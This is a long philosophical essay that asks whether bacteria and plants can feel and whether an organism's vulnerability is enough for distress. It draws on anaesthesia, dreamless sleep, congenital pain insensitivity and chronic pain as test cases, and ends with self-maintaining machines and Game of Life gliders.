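Critics also appeal to parsimony, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that work equally well. In *Plant sentience*, Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023) object that advocates of plant sentience overlook the most parsimonious explanations of what plants do. This would be a good reason to leave feeling out if it were something in addition to a plant's signals, but feeling might consist in certain signals, as the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules. In that case, explaining what a plant does without mentioning feeling would not show that feeling is absent, just as describing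 the motion of every molecule without mentioning temperature would not show that the gas has none.

This comparison gives biopsychists little support because, as Ball objects, nobody can yet see how a cell's workings would add up to a feeling. Parsimony therefore gives some reason to leave feeling out of biology, but how strong a reason depends on whether feeling is something in addition to those workings, which is part of the dispute.

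### Applying the argument to animals and people

If explaining behaviour by a mechanism were enough to show that feeling is absent, the same inference would apply to dogs. A physiologist may one day explain every movement of an injured dog by nerves and muscles, but most people would not conclude that the dog had felt nothing. Thompson says that when he has to consider only what best explains the behaviour of bacteria, he can stop seeing them as feeling, but that he can do the same with animals. Philosophers who think we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically like us but without experience, claim that they can do the same with human beings.

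Our own case is different because our pain is itself one of the things to be explained, not a hypothesis we adopt to explain why we wince. Critics who accept that dogs feel but deny that plants do therefore need to argue that dogs resemble us in the ways that matter and plants don't. That may well be true, but it is a different argument, which doesn't depend on whether behavior can be completely explained without feeling.

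Birch's discussion of the nematode worm *C. elegans* is an example of the better argument. The worm will cross a surface that dries it out to reach an attractive smell, but only when it is hungry enough. This looks like weighing a risk against a reward, which many researchers treat as a sign of feeling. But the nerve cell that registers hunger probably just turns down the cell that detects the threat, through a single connection. Hermit crabs, by contrast, put up with stronger electric shocks before leaving a better shell, so they seem to represent the value of what they would lose.

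Both animals' behaviour has a mechanism, but Birch discounts only the worm's behaviour as evidence of feeling, because its mechanism is no more complex than our own unconscious reflexes. On this approach, an explanation without feeling lowers our confidence that feeling is present when it describes a kind of mechanism that works in us without feeling. Much of what biologists know about bacteria concerns mechanisms of this kind. A receptor that acts on a motor through two or three proteins is at least as direct as the worm's single connection.

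### What people do without feeling it

Ginsburg and Jablonka make a broader version of this argument against Reber by pointing to how much people do unconsciously. Birch notes that when he picks up a cup, he does not feel his grip tighten and loosen slightly to keep it from slipping, nor does he feel his pituitary gland release hormones. Thompson reports that Ginsburg and Jablonka also consider the assumption that a cell's stress responses bring feelings with them to be an axiom rather than an argument.

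Thompson replies that such processes depend on the life of a conscious creature. This reply relies on Ginsburg and Jablonka's own premise that consciousness is a "mode of being" of a whole creature.

This reply works against anyone who treats the human examples as proof that bacteria feel nothing. But it doesn't defend the claim that evaluation requires feeling, because a single unfelt evaluation anywhere would be a counterexample.

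Some unfelt activities also depend less on a conscious life than adjusting one's grip does. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?*, offers three models for imagining a snail without experience:

- The human gut has about half a billion neurons of its own, which can go on running digestion after someone cuts their connection to the brain.
- A toy robot responds to light and touch, and an advanced one can store information and adjust its responses.
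- A person in dreamless sleep turns over to get comfortable and wakes at a loud noise.

A biopsychist can dismiss the severed gut because it is still part of a conscious creature, and the robot because it isn't alive. The sleeper is harder to dismiss, because the whole organism is responding and most people think it feels nothing. Thompson could answer that a sleeper is still the kind of creature that feels, and Schwitzgebel notes that some people doubt that dreamless sleep lacks experience. If it does lack experience, a whole living organism can sense and respond for hours without feeling. Then an unfeeling bacterium is easy to conceive, but we still don't know whether any bacterium is like that.

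### The circle

We can use resemblance as evidence only if we know which resemblances matter. A bacterium regulates itself, as a person does, but has no neurons. A theory of consciousness should let us decide which of these facts matters, but Schwitzgebel argues that we can't justify such a theory without already assuming something about which beings feel.

Suppose a theorist proposes that consciousness requires a brain that makes information available to many of its parts at once. To test the theory, we would look for a creature that feels without such a brain, or one that has such a brain and doesn't feel. A biopsychist offers bacteria as an example of the first. The theorist replies that bacteria feel nothing, but the theorist's evidence for this is the theory being tested. The biopsychist's claim that bacteria feel has the same problem, because it rests on a rival theory.

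Schwitzgebel adds that all theories of consciousness rely on people's reports of their own experience or on introspection, so their evidence comes from a single species. Theories that agree about humans can therefore disagree completely about snails, and evidence from humans may not show which theory is right.

The same difficulty affects the behavioural signs, or markers, that researchers use when they have no theory. As with unlimited associative learning, nobody can independently identify creatures that feel nothing and test a marker on them. Dung (2023), in *From animal to plant sentience*, thinks that the plant behaviour reported so far falls short of the standards used for animals. But for the same reason, he argues, even if plants did show some marker of animal sentience, we would not know whether to conclude that plants feel or that the marker is a bad one. If someone replicated the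 pea experiment tomorrow, Reber would probably conclude that plants feel, and Taiz that the marker is bad.

Thompson thinks the circle seems unavoidable, and that people differ in the assumptions they bring to it. Ginsburg and Jablonka assume that certain cognitive abilities constitute consciousness. Biopsychists separate feeling from cognition and assume that feeling is far more widespread. He says integrated information theory does not avoid the circle either, because few people will accept it unless they are already drawn to the idea that consciousness is everywhere.

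A circle like this can be overcome. Early makers of thermometers needed something with a constant temperature to test their instruments, but needed instruments to find out whether anything, such as boiling water, had a constant temperature. Over many years they improved both their instruments and their knowledge of constant temperatures by comparing different instruments on the same substances. Consciousness researchers can do some of this with people, by comparing how people behave when they are and are not aware of a stimulus. The results may extend to monkeys, and perhaps to birds, but each step away from humans requires more assumptions, and bacteria are about as far from humans as an organism can be.

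### Feeling by degrees

If feeling comes in degrees, we may not have to decide where it starts. According to Thompson, Peter Godfrey-Smith's view in *Metazoa* (2020) is that what goes on inside an animal can be more or less experiential, so "Is it conscious?" may have no yes-or-no answer. This helps with a puzzle that Schwitzgebel raises. If dogs feel and some simpler animal with complex senses does not, then somewhere between them feeling either vanishes suddenly or fades while the senses stay sharp. Schwitzgebel finds neither idea attractive, but fading is less mysterious if feeling comes in degrees.

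Godfrey-Smith grants that plants and bacteria have minimal cognition, so gradualism leads him to ask why they should not have minimal sentience too. He calls this the biggest uncertainty he faced in writing the book. He ultimately rejects biopsychism because, when one looks at bacteria and how they work, "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture".

Thompson points out that this is a report of how bacteria look to Godfrey-Smith. Thompson has no difficulty seeing feeling in videos of bacteria, and says that his perception of life changed when Lynn Margulis showed him her films of microbes. If two informed people can see bacteria so differently, neither impression is good evidence of whether bacteria feel. Majority opinion isn't good evidence either. *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied* (Terrill and Veit, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 7% of philosophers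 accepted or leaned towards the view that some plants are conscious, but the survey mainly measures what philosophers assume.

Thompson may be a little unfair, since Godfrey-Smith says he is looking at how bacteria do things as well as what they do. Someone who pointed to bacteria's separate sensory pathways would be giving a reason others could assess, though it would still rest on the assumption that feeling requires a creature's senses to work together.

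Gradualism doesn't imply that bacteria feel slightly, since feeling could come in degrees and still be entirely absent in them. Terrill and Veit suggest that if the advocates of plant sentience are right, plants may have "quasi-sentience", a rudimentary capacity for experience that gives them some moral status, though less than animals have. They define sentience broadly enough to cover any experience, pleasant or not, so a plant could be quasi-sentient without being capable of distress.

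### Markers without a theory

Birch has proposed a "theory-light" way of studying consciousness in animals, and philosophers have begun to consider it for plants. The researcher assumes only that conscious perception helps with certain tasks, whatever the reason, and finds out which tasks people can do only when they are aware of the stimulus. If an animal can do those tasks too, it is more likely to be conscious.

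Birch argues that whether learning is evidence of sentience depends on the task. Experimenters have produced a simple kind of operant conditioning in single nerve cells taken from a sea slug, which fired more after a reward signal. He concludes that this sort of learning should not count as evidence. A harder task requires different responses to different visual cues, and people seem to need to be aware of the cues to learn it. Nobody has tested snails on a task like that.

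If plants passed such a test in several laboratories, the probability that they feel would rise. Evidence that people can do the same task without awareness would cancel that increase. Failure would be weaker evidence, because tasks designed for creatures that see and move quickly may not suit an organism that responds mainly by growing, just as a person who cannot speak fails every test that requires speech. The method also assumes that feeling is tied to the same abilities in plants as in people, and this assumption is weaker the less alike two organisms are.

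Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) think that showing plants to be sentient would require finding something in them that does the job of the mechanisms behind sentient creatures' behaviour, and that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. They see no clear evidence that plants integrate information about their own state, their own movement and their surroundings. Such evidence would make them more confident that plants are sentient, while a convincing demonstration that plants lack this integration should make them less so.

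### Candidates, priorities and everything else

Governments and farmers have to make decisions before anyone settles which creatures are sentient. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends that they ask which of three categories a creature belongs in, rather than whether it is sentient. A creature is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to work out what might harm the creature and what precautions to take. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions. The third category is everything else.

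Birch counts octopuses, many crustaceans and adult insects as candidates for sentience, and snails, spiders and nematodes as priorities for investigation. He puts plants and single-celled organisms in neither group. In *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity* (2023), he explains why the flexible growth of plants does not persuade him that they are sentient. Animal embryos also develop flexibly, but biologists don't take this as a sign that embryos feel, because sentience is a product of animal development and does not guide it. He asks that plants be held to the same standard.

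Someone who thinks plants feel could object that comparing them with embryos is unfair. An embryo grows to build a body that will act later, whereas a plant grows to reach light and avoid harm, so growth is the nearest thing a plant has to behaviour. That is a good reason to study plant growth with the tests used for animal behaviour, but flexible growth by itself is not evidence of feeling.

Birch thinks the case for single cells is even weaker. Reber, Baluška and William Miller claimed that bacteria and similar cells meet the criteria Birch and his colleagues use for pain, if the references to nerves are removed. Birch replies that the only data Reber and Baluška cited for avoidance learning in single cells in a 2021 review were Herbert Jennings's anecdotal observations of *Stentor* from the early 1900s. *Stentor* is a large, complex single-celled organism, not a bacterium.

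Octopuses show the signs of pain that Draguhn and colleagues look for, such as guarding a wound, and also come to prefer a chamber where they received a local anaesthetic. Birch says that comparable results in plants would shake his confidence, as would a plant structure comparable to the parts of insect and octopus brains that integrate information. Without either finding, plants stay in the lowest category, "neither", which does not mean "known to feel nothing".

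The philosopher Farhan Lakhany objects that Birch's framework is less neutral than Birch intends. Birch treats biopsychism as a view that reasonable people can hold, yet he asks for kinds of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Keeping that demand means siding against biopsychism, but dropping it would make every living thing a candidate for sentience, and the framework would then give no guidance.

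The objection is largely right about what counts as a realistic possibility. But Birch's definition also requires enough evidence to identify risks and design precautions, and this requirement makes practical sense even if biopsychism is true. Someone who became convinced that grass feels would still not know whether mowing, shade or drought is worst for it.

### Who has to prove what

Mallatt and colleagues think that advocates of plant sentience are making an extraordinary claim without accepting the full burden of proving it. They also accuse these advocates of assuming that plants must be either hardwired or sentient. That is a false dichotomy, since a plant could adjust flexibly to its circumstances and feel nothing. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo do at least distinguish cognition from sentience elsewhere.

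A burden of proof determines who should produce evidence and what to assume in the meantime, but it can't show that the claim is false. Which claim counts as extraordinary also depends on one's starting assumptions. Terrill and Veit mention a proposal by Tilo Henning and Moritz Mittelbach to make plant sentience the null hypothesis, which stands until evidence overturns it. In *Plant sentience revisited*, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin answer their critics partly by warning against double standards for plants and animals.

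Sentience makes a poor null hypothesis for plants because nobody has said what result would overturn it. The critics' default is that plants do not feel, and a plant that learned to avoid places where something had harmed it would count against that. The default is also sensible for biologists, who can study everything a plant does without assuming that it feels. But they should hold it as a working assumption, and explaining another wound signal without feeling should not make them much surer of it.

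### Comparing explanations

Some recent work leaves feeling aside and examines only which capacities plants have. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive*, a paper for a 2026 conference, proposes an "Explanatory Parity Heuristic". Under this heuristic, there is some support for attributing an animal's ability to a plant if the best explanations of the animal's ability and the plant's behaviour rely on similar ways of organising information. The support disappears if a simpler account explains the plant's behaviour just as well.

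The paper's example is an experiment on risk by Efrat Dener and colleagues (2016). They divided the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients, steady in one and varying in the other. The plants favoured the varying pot when the average was low and the steady pot when it was high. An animal shows the same pattern when it gambles on a rich patch while hungry but not while well fed.

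A simple growth rule might produce this pattern without the plant registering risk. In an invented example, growth in each pot is n²/(n² + 1), where n is the current nutrient concentration.

| Average supply | Growth with a steady supply | Growth with a varying supply |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.25 (half the time at 0, half at 1) |
| High (2) | 0.80 | 0.70 (half the time at 1, half at 3) |

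Each root responds only to the nutrients around it, but more roots grow in the varying pot when nutrients are scarce and in the steady pot when they are plentiful. We should be less confident that peas assess risk if measurements of real pea roots fitted a curve based only on local nutrients, and more confident if roots in one pot changed their growth according to how variable the other pot was. Neither result would be much evidence about feeling, because the heuristic concerns cognition and an animal might assess risk without feeling anything.

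### Refusing the question

Some enactivists object that trying to detect sentience treats it as a property an individual either has or lacks, takes human experience as the standard, and has people judge other organisms from outside. They would rather start from our own participation in a sentient world and learn about other organisms by living with them and caring about them. On this view, more tests would not help until people changed how they thought about sentience.

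They are right that researchers often confuse feeling with self-awareness, as when they use mirror recognition to judge how much an animal's experience matters. Attentive gardeners and field biologists may also notice things about an organism that a standard test misses. But people can share sentience with a plant only if the plant is sentient. Because they decline to ask whether it is, no finding could raise or lower confidence in their view, and a gardener who wants to know whether pruning hurts the roses still needs an answer.

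## Whether vulnerability and distress can come apart

Suppose the gardener somehow found out that roses feel nothing when someone prunes them. It would follow that an organism can be vulnerable without feeling distress, but several other connections between the two might still hold. They are easy to confuse because, in a person with a broken leg, all of them seem to hold at once:

- Precariousness is enough for distress. Any precarious organism feels something unpleasant when its continuation is under threat.
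- Precariousness is necessary for distress. Only precarious things can feel it.
- Precariousness is enough for distress when combined with something else, such as a nervous system.
- Distress is about precariousness. A creature that feels bad is feeling that its own life is going badly.

If a bacterium is precarious but feels nothing, that shows only that precariousness isn't enough for distress. Precariousness could still be necessary, just as oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire even though most things surrounded by oxygen aren't burning. A bacterium also has no nervous system, so it can't show what happens when precariousness and a nervous system occur together. And if it feels no distress, it can't show what distress is about in creatures that feel it.

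The claim that precariousness and a certain kind of brain activity together are enough for distress would be trivially true if the brain activity were enough by itself. Anyone who thinks vulnerability matters has to add that the brain activity would not produce distress without it. Damasio and Damasio hold something close to this, since they think consciousness arises in creatures with nervous systems but "*not* from the nervous system alone". Whatever is combined with precariousness must also be something that bacteria and plants lack. If it were metabolism, an unfeeling bacterium would have both and so refute the combined claim as well.

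### How confident anyone can be that precariousness is enough

If precariousness is enough for distress, then starving bacteria and plants under attack both feel distress. Nobody can reasonably be more confident in a claim than in something it implies, so confidence that precariousness is enough can't exceed confidence that bacteria and plants both feel. More exactly:

P(precariousness is enough) = P(both feel) × P(precariousness is enough, if both feel)

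The last factor matters because bacteria and plants might feel for some other reason. Perhaps every excitable cell feels, or all matter does, as Haeckel thought. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. In the table, "feel" means "feel distress under threat".

| | Bacteria feel | Plants feel, if bacteria do | Precariousness is enough, if both feel | Precariousness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
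| A doubter | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| The same doubter, conceding everything else | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Someone sure about cells but unsure about plants | 95% | 50% | 50% | 24% |

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that bacteria feel can therefore give at most a 10% chance to the claim that precariousness is enough. The last row roughly describes Reber's position in 2018, when he believed that single cells feel but was agnostic about plants. Even if he had been certain about bacteria, he should not have been very confident that precariousness is enough.

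The doubter's 10% does not limit how confident they can be in the other three claims, so they could still be 90% sure that only precarious things feel distress. But the claims can affect one another indirectly. Someone who accepted all of them on Jonas's authority should trust each one less on learning that bacteria feel nothing, because Jonas would have proved less reliable than they thought.

### Failing in fact and failing in principle

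The link between vulnerability and distress fails in fact if some actual organism is under threat and feels nothing, and in principle if such an organism is possible, even if none has ever lived.

We can easily imagine a bacterium that struggles to survive and feels nothing, which shows at most that vulnerability without distress is possible in principle. Philosophers who think zombies are conceivable can also imagine a human brain in the state that normally accompanies agony, but without the agony. Few of them conclude that brain states are a poor guide to pain in actual people. A biopsychist could likewise agree that an unfeeling bacterium is conceivable and still maintain that, given the laws of nature, every bacterium feels.

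Two traits can always occur together without one depending on the other. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich imagines that a quirk of development made all bird feathers blue. Every bird's wings would then be blue, but the color would contribute nothing to flight. Similarly, every creature that we know feels distress is precarious. This may be because distress depends on precariousness, or because only living things have so far become complex enough to feel. Studying organisms can't help us decide, since any organism active enough to feel would also be precarious. The claim that distress requires precariousness is therefore largely untested, although it has no known exceptions.

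Whether an organism could evaluate a threat without feeling it also depends on what valence is. *Consciousness at sea* describes two accounts that the philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes. On a hedonic account, valence is a felt goodness or badness in an experience, so nothing could have valence without feeling. On the account Carruthers prefers, valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature, somewhat as a fuel gauge shows how much fuel is left. Such a representation could guide behaviour even if the creature felt nothing.

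The hedonic account, on which valence is always felt, may imply that more organisms have feelings than its defenders expect. Some snails and slugs have a circuit that marks incoming signals as rewarding or aversive and then promotes approach or avoidance. Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that it has too few neurons to produce feelings. But if those marks are valence, the hedonic account implies that these animals feel, however few neurons are involved. If approach and avoidance are reliable signs of valence, it implies that bacteria feel too. A defender can deny that the circuit's marks are valence, but then needs some other way to tell which animals have valence.

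Evidence from human moods doesn't settle the matter. A man can be irritable all morning without realising it and judge his colleagues more harshly as a result. His irritability seems to be unfelt valence, but he may have felt it without recognising the feeling. Cases in which someone's body is clearly under threat are more useful.

### Surgery under general anaesthesia

An anaesthetised patient is as precarious as anyone else. When a surgeon cuts into them, blood clots and immune cells gather at the wound, and the adrenal glands often release more stress hormones. But most people think the patient feels no distress if the anaesthetic works properly.

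Under anaesthesia, the brain may still process signals from a surgical wound. According to *Machines, mathematics, and modules*, a review of attempts to measure pain during surgery, anaesthetic gases seem to disconnect the frontal and parietal regions of the cortex from each other, with little evidence of change below the cortex. The gases don't completely block the brain's pain systems. So a threat to the body can affect both its tissues and parts of the brain while the person apparently feels nothing.

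"Apparently" is needed because a still, silent patient may be conscious. In the isolated forearm technique, an anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving a paralysing drug. The drug doesn't reach that hand, so the patient can still squeeze with it when asked. *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* cites estimates that as many as 44% of patients respond. Many remember nothing afterwards, but this doesn't show that they experienced nothing. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes an experiment in which the anaesthetic etomidate impaired memory in ordinary mice but not in mice without one type of receptor, although it sedated both groups about equally. Forgetting and unconsciousness therefore have partly separate mechanisms.

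Unresponsive people may also be dreaming. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports interviews with participants after periods of unresponsiveness under different anaesthetics. Four of 11 given propofol, five of 11 given sevoflurane and 15 of 18 given dexmedetomidine described dreamlike experiences, but none reported being aware of their surroundings. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, distinguish between responding, being connected to one's surroundings and having experiences, which people often confuse. Ketamine can leave a patient unresponsive while the brain's electrical activity stays nearly as complex as in waking.

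These findings are a serious problem for the claim that anaesthetised patients have no experience. They are a smaller problem for the claim that an organism can be vulnerable without being distressed, which requires only that the patient isn't distressed. A woman who dreams of a beach while a surgeon removes her appendix is conscious and injured, but not distressed by the injury. Even patients who can squeeze a hand on request may not be suffering. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* cites a review which found that they don't spontaneously move the free hand as if to alert the staff. The drugs might have taken away their initiative as well as their pain, and some patients do wake during surgery and suffer terribly. But if even one patient undergoes surgery without distress, a threat to a precarious organism is not sufficient for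 distress.

A biopsychist could answer that the patient's cells go on feeling even though the patient doesn't. Thompson compares Reber and Baluška's view of the body to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without noticing the sound of any single wave. Under anaesthesia, the roar might stop while the waves continued. But this answer conflicts with Baluška and Reber's suggestion that single cells' sensitivity to anaesthetics may be evidence that the cells feel, which makes sense only if anaesthetics remove the cells' feeling. A cell that recovers from ether was alive and precarious throughout, so on that reasoning it was precarious without feeling for a time.

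### Sleep without dreams

Dreamless sleep is a more familiar example, though the evidence about it is just as indirect. Researchers wake people and ask what was going through their minds. In *A dream EEG and mentation database*, Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) say that about 85% of people report dreaming when woken from rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, compared with 40–60% from other stages. They also combined 20 datasets covering 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. People reported experiences less often after deeper non-REM sleep, and electrical recordings made before waking could be used to predict whether a person would report one. The reports therefore reflect something about the sleeping brain, though it might be how well the brain stores memories.

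Some people who report no experience on waking may have had a very simple one. In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, participants said they had slept more deeply when they reported an experience than when they reported none. This is odd if they were unconscious whenever they reported none. One explanation is that some sleepers keep a bare sense of being present, or of time passing, that is too faint to show up in their answers to the usual questions.

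A bare sense of presence isn't distress. A peaceful sleeper is precarious but, as far as anyone can tell, not distressed, so precariousness alone doesn't produce constant distress. The example doesn't refute the more sensible claim that precarious organisms feel distress when threatened, because a sleeper in a warm bed is in no danger.

Sleep apnoea comes closer to showing vulnerability without distress. In its most common form, the throat closes repeatedly during the night. Oxygen in the blood falls, carbon dioxide rises, the brain rouses for a few seconds, and breathing starts again. This can happen hundreds of times a night, and many people learn about it only because somebody else hears them gasp. Their bodies detect a threat and act on it in time, much as a bacterium does, with no distress that they can report. They may have felt some and forgotten it, so this evidence is weaker than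 that from surgery.

### Injury without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt physical pain. They are awake and can describe what they feel, so their reports don't depend on what they remember after waking. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* describes several genetic causes. Variants in the gene *PRDM12* prevent the nerve cells that detect harm from developing. Variants in *NTRK1* disrupt a growth signal that these cells need, so the body loses its thinnest sensory fibres. People with *NTRK1* variants also can't sweat, which makes overheating dangerous.

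In a third form, the nerve cells develop but can't send the signal. The gene *SCN9A* codes for a channel called NaV1.7 in the membranes of sensory neurons. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* explains that NaV1.7 amplifies small changes in voltage. Normally, this amplification makes the neuron fire after a burn or cut. Without a working channel, the neuron doesn't fire in response to a painful stimulus. People with this form usually can't smell either, because neurons in the nose depend on the same channel, but their other senses work.

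Children with congenital insensitivity to pain injure themselves, break bones and burn their skin without noticing. Those with *PRDM12* variants may have scarred corneas because they make too few tears and blink too little, according to *Ocular manifestations among patients with congenital insensitivity to pain*. Some people with the condition die of injuries and illnesses they failed to detect, according to *Identification of founder and novel mutations that cause congenital insensitivity to pain*.

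A child with a disorder that prevents pain can walk on a broken ankle without feeling pain from the break, even though the ankle is damaged and needs treatment. Cells at the fracture still respond to the damage with inflammation and new bone. The child can be distressed about other things, and may be upset to learn that the ankle is broken, so the disorder removes only one of the ways a threat can cause distress.

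An enactivist might reply that the child's body can't make sense of a threat it doesn't detect, just as a bacterium can't make sense of a toxin it has no receptor for. That is a reasonable account of the child's behaviour but not of the repair, which is an organised response to damage that helps the child survive. If such responses were enough for distress, we would expect some distress whenever bone cells mend a fracture. In people, at least, distress about an injury seems to depend on signals in particular nerves. This supports the view that distress requires something more than precariousness. But it doesn't show that a bacterium, which has no nerves, feels nothing.

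### Pain without injury

Chronic pain shows the opposite, because it can continue after the threat has gone. The definition that the International Association for the Study of Pain adopted in 2020 allows for pain without tissue damage, since it includes unpleasant experiences that resemble those associated with actual or potential damage. *Towards an individualised approach to pain management in inflammatory arthritis* counts pain that outlasts tissue repair as a disease in its own right.

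The association recognises a category called nociplastic pain, in which the body's system for detecting harm has changed although doctors find no clear evidence of damage, threatened damage or nerve disease. *Applying Nociplastic Pain Criteria in Chronic Musculoskeletal Conditions* names central sensitisation as the main mechanism. Neurons in the brain and spinal cord respond too strongly to ordinary signals, and the pathways that normally dampen pain stop working properly. Connections also strengthen in the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the brain that contributes to the unpleasantness of pain. A light touch may then hurt, or pain may arise with no trigger, and this pain no longer protects the person.

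Doctors sometimes miss damage, and *Nociplastic pain*, a 2026 review, notes that many patients have more than one kind of pain. But it is unlikely that every patient has a hidden injury that matches their pain. Some people are probably in great distress when little or nothing threatens their bodies.

The two conditions show that pain depends more directly on what the nervous system does than on the state of the tissue. Patients with either condition are still alive and precarious, so neither condition separates distress from precariousness. Chronic pain shows that distress doesn't require a present threat, but it leaves open whether distress requires precariousness.

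It also leaves room for the idea that distress is about precariousness, since a pain can present the body as injured even when there is no injury. Several scientists connect feeling with the body in this way. *Continuous Organismic Sentience* quotes the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who calls consciousness "fundamentally affective" and an extended form of homeostasis. It also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks the deepest layers of conscious selfhood are closely tied to the interior of the body.

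The idea that distress is about the body's precariousness works well for hunger, thirst and breathlessness. It works less well for a parent whose child is ill, because the parent's own survival isn't at stake, and some parents would give up their lives to save the child. "Precariousness" covers this case only if it means that the parent's life is going badly in a wider sense, rather than that the parent's body would run down. It is safer to say that some basic kinds of distress are about the body's precariousness and that others grew out of them or evolved for different purposes. Natural selection would favour distress over a sick child because the child carries the parent's genes.

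### Immune systems and insect colonies

Another problem for the claim that precariousness is enough for distress is that organisms may not be the only precarious things that maintain themselves. Thompson names the immune system and insect colonies as candidate autonomous systems that "we do not think of as sentient individuals".

Immune systems and honey bee colonies are plausible candidates for adaptive precarious networks. Immune cells send one another signals to multiply, survive or become less active, and many die if they stop receiving them. A honey bee colony depends on its queen for eggs and on its workers for food, and neither lasts long without the other. A colony also responds to threats. When the nest cools, workers shiver to warm the brood, and when it overheats, they fan their wings and spread water. If being an adaptive precarious network were enough for distress, a colony on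 a freezing night would be in distress regardless of what its bees felt.

An enactivist who believes that precariousness is enough for feeling could deny that these systems are autonomous, perhaps because the immune system depends so heavily on the rest of the body. That would be reasonable, but a leaf cell or a gut bacterium also depends on its surroundings, so it would take a careful definition to exclude one and keep the other. The enactivist could also accept that colonies feel. Nobody can prove that they don't, and most people finding the idea absurd is weak evidence against it, as it is with bacteria. But then they can't be more confident that precariousness is enough than that a hive can suffer.

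The most natural option is to restrict the claim to things that are autopoietic in the strict sense, meaning that they make their own molecules and enclose themselves in a boundary. This includes bacteria and leaf cells but excludes colonies. But a colony can run down just as a cell can. If the cell feels and the colony doesn't, vulnerability can't explain the difference, and the enactivist has to explain why chemical self-production matters to feeling.

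### Keeping a weaker link

Enactivists can give up the claim that precariousness is enough for distress and still keep much of their view. Their simplest reply is that an organism's needs are real whether or not it feels them. According to Seniuk's (2015) review of *The Feeling Body*, Giovanna Colombetti takes being affected to mean showing "a lack of indifference" and an interest in one's own existence, a condition she calls primordial affectivity. A starving bacterium could be affected in that sense without having any experience.

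This reply fits all the clinical cases. The broken ankle needs setting even if it doesn't hurt, and the anaesthetised patient still needs oxygen. The reply also lets enactivists keep Jonas's insight that things can go well or badly for an organism but not for a rock. But they have to stop treating concern as evidence of distress.

Another reply is that all living things feel, but bacteria and plants feel too faintly for anyone to notice. The sleep research gives this some support, since it suggests that people can have experiences too slight to report. But if precariousness were the source of feeling, we might expect feeling to grow stronger with danger, and in people it often doesn't. A patient in major surgery is in more danger than a patient with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain, but usually feels far less, so something other than the degree of threat must account for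 most of the difference. A defender can say that precariousness supplies a faint minimum and the nervous system supplies the rest, but nobody has a way to detect that minimum, so the evidence from people supports only the nervous system's contribution.

A third reply is that only some autonomous systems feel, as Thompson once tentatively held. A chapter that Stapleton co-wrote takes a middle position. It holds that any genuine agent must live its embodiment affectively but need not have an explicit sense of being a subject, and that agency feels different in organisms large and complex enough to need a nervous system. If a bacterium's affective life involves feeling, this view is a version of the claim that precariousness is enough for feeling, and it has the same problems. If not, the view belongs with Colombetti's.

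The view that only some autonomous systems feel can easily accommodate bacteria, plants, immune systems and colonies that feel nothing. Its defenders still have to explain what distinguishes the systems that feel. Having a nervous system is not enough, because an anaesthetised patient may feel no distress despite having a precarious body and a nervous system connected to it in the usual way. The difference must therefore be something the nervous system does only some of the time.

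Autonomy might then help to identify the subject of a feeling, even if it can't settle whether there is any feeling. Thompson makes a similar suggestion about panpsychism. If all matter has some trace of feeling, we still need to know why a dog is a single subject and a heap of sand isn't one. He proposes that the boundaries of a subject may be those of a self-producing system, or of a larger system built from such systems. Similarly, a nervous system could produce distress that belongs to the animal because the animal is what maintains itself. Bacteria could still maintain themselves without feeling anything. This account is harder to apply to a patient in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres. Some philosophers think that such a patient has two streams of experience, though only one body is keeping itself alive.

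## What follows for machines that maintain themselves

Studying organisms can't settle whether distress depends on precariousness, but studying machines might. An engineer could build a machine that maintains itself but lacks most of what animals have, or one that processes information in elaborate ways but does nothing to keep itself going. Thompson sets aside whether artificial things could be sentient, but he has in mind robots that don't closely match organisms in organisation or function. An artificial cell that did match them would presumably count as an organism, and his question about bacteria would apply to it.

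### Limits that a designer sets and limits that a system generates

An engineer can give almost any program a limit and call crossing it death, but nobody sets the limits of a bacterium. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, examine this difference by dividing precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Roughly, these concern whether the whole can fall apart, whether its processes would stop without one another, and whether its materials run down unless something renews them. In each case they ask which features are part of the system's definition from the start and which emerge from its activity, and only the emergent ones can disintegrate for lack of upkeep.

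Their example is a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, an on-square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off-square turns on if exactly three are. A glider has five on-squares:

```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

After four steps the glider's shape reappears one square down and to the right. The glider lasts only because its squares keep switching one another on. If someone turns off the top square, the other four become a ring of six squares within three steps, which never changes again.

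Whether a glider survives also depends on its surroundings. An extra on-square two rows above its top square turns off without affecting it, but one two rows below the middle of its bottom row changes the next pattern into something that isn't a glider. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* classifies all possible disturbances this way, as destructive or nondestructive.

A glider in Conway's Game of Life does nothing to avoid encounters that would destroy it. A square affects only its immediate neighbours at each step, so a glider about to meet a fatal square is in the same state as one with a clear path ahead. The glider models precariousness well, but it is not adaptive, because it cannot detect a threat before the threat reaches it.

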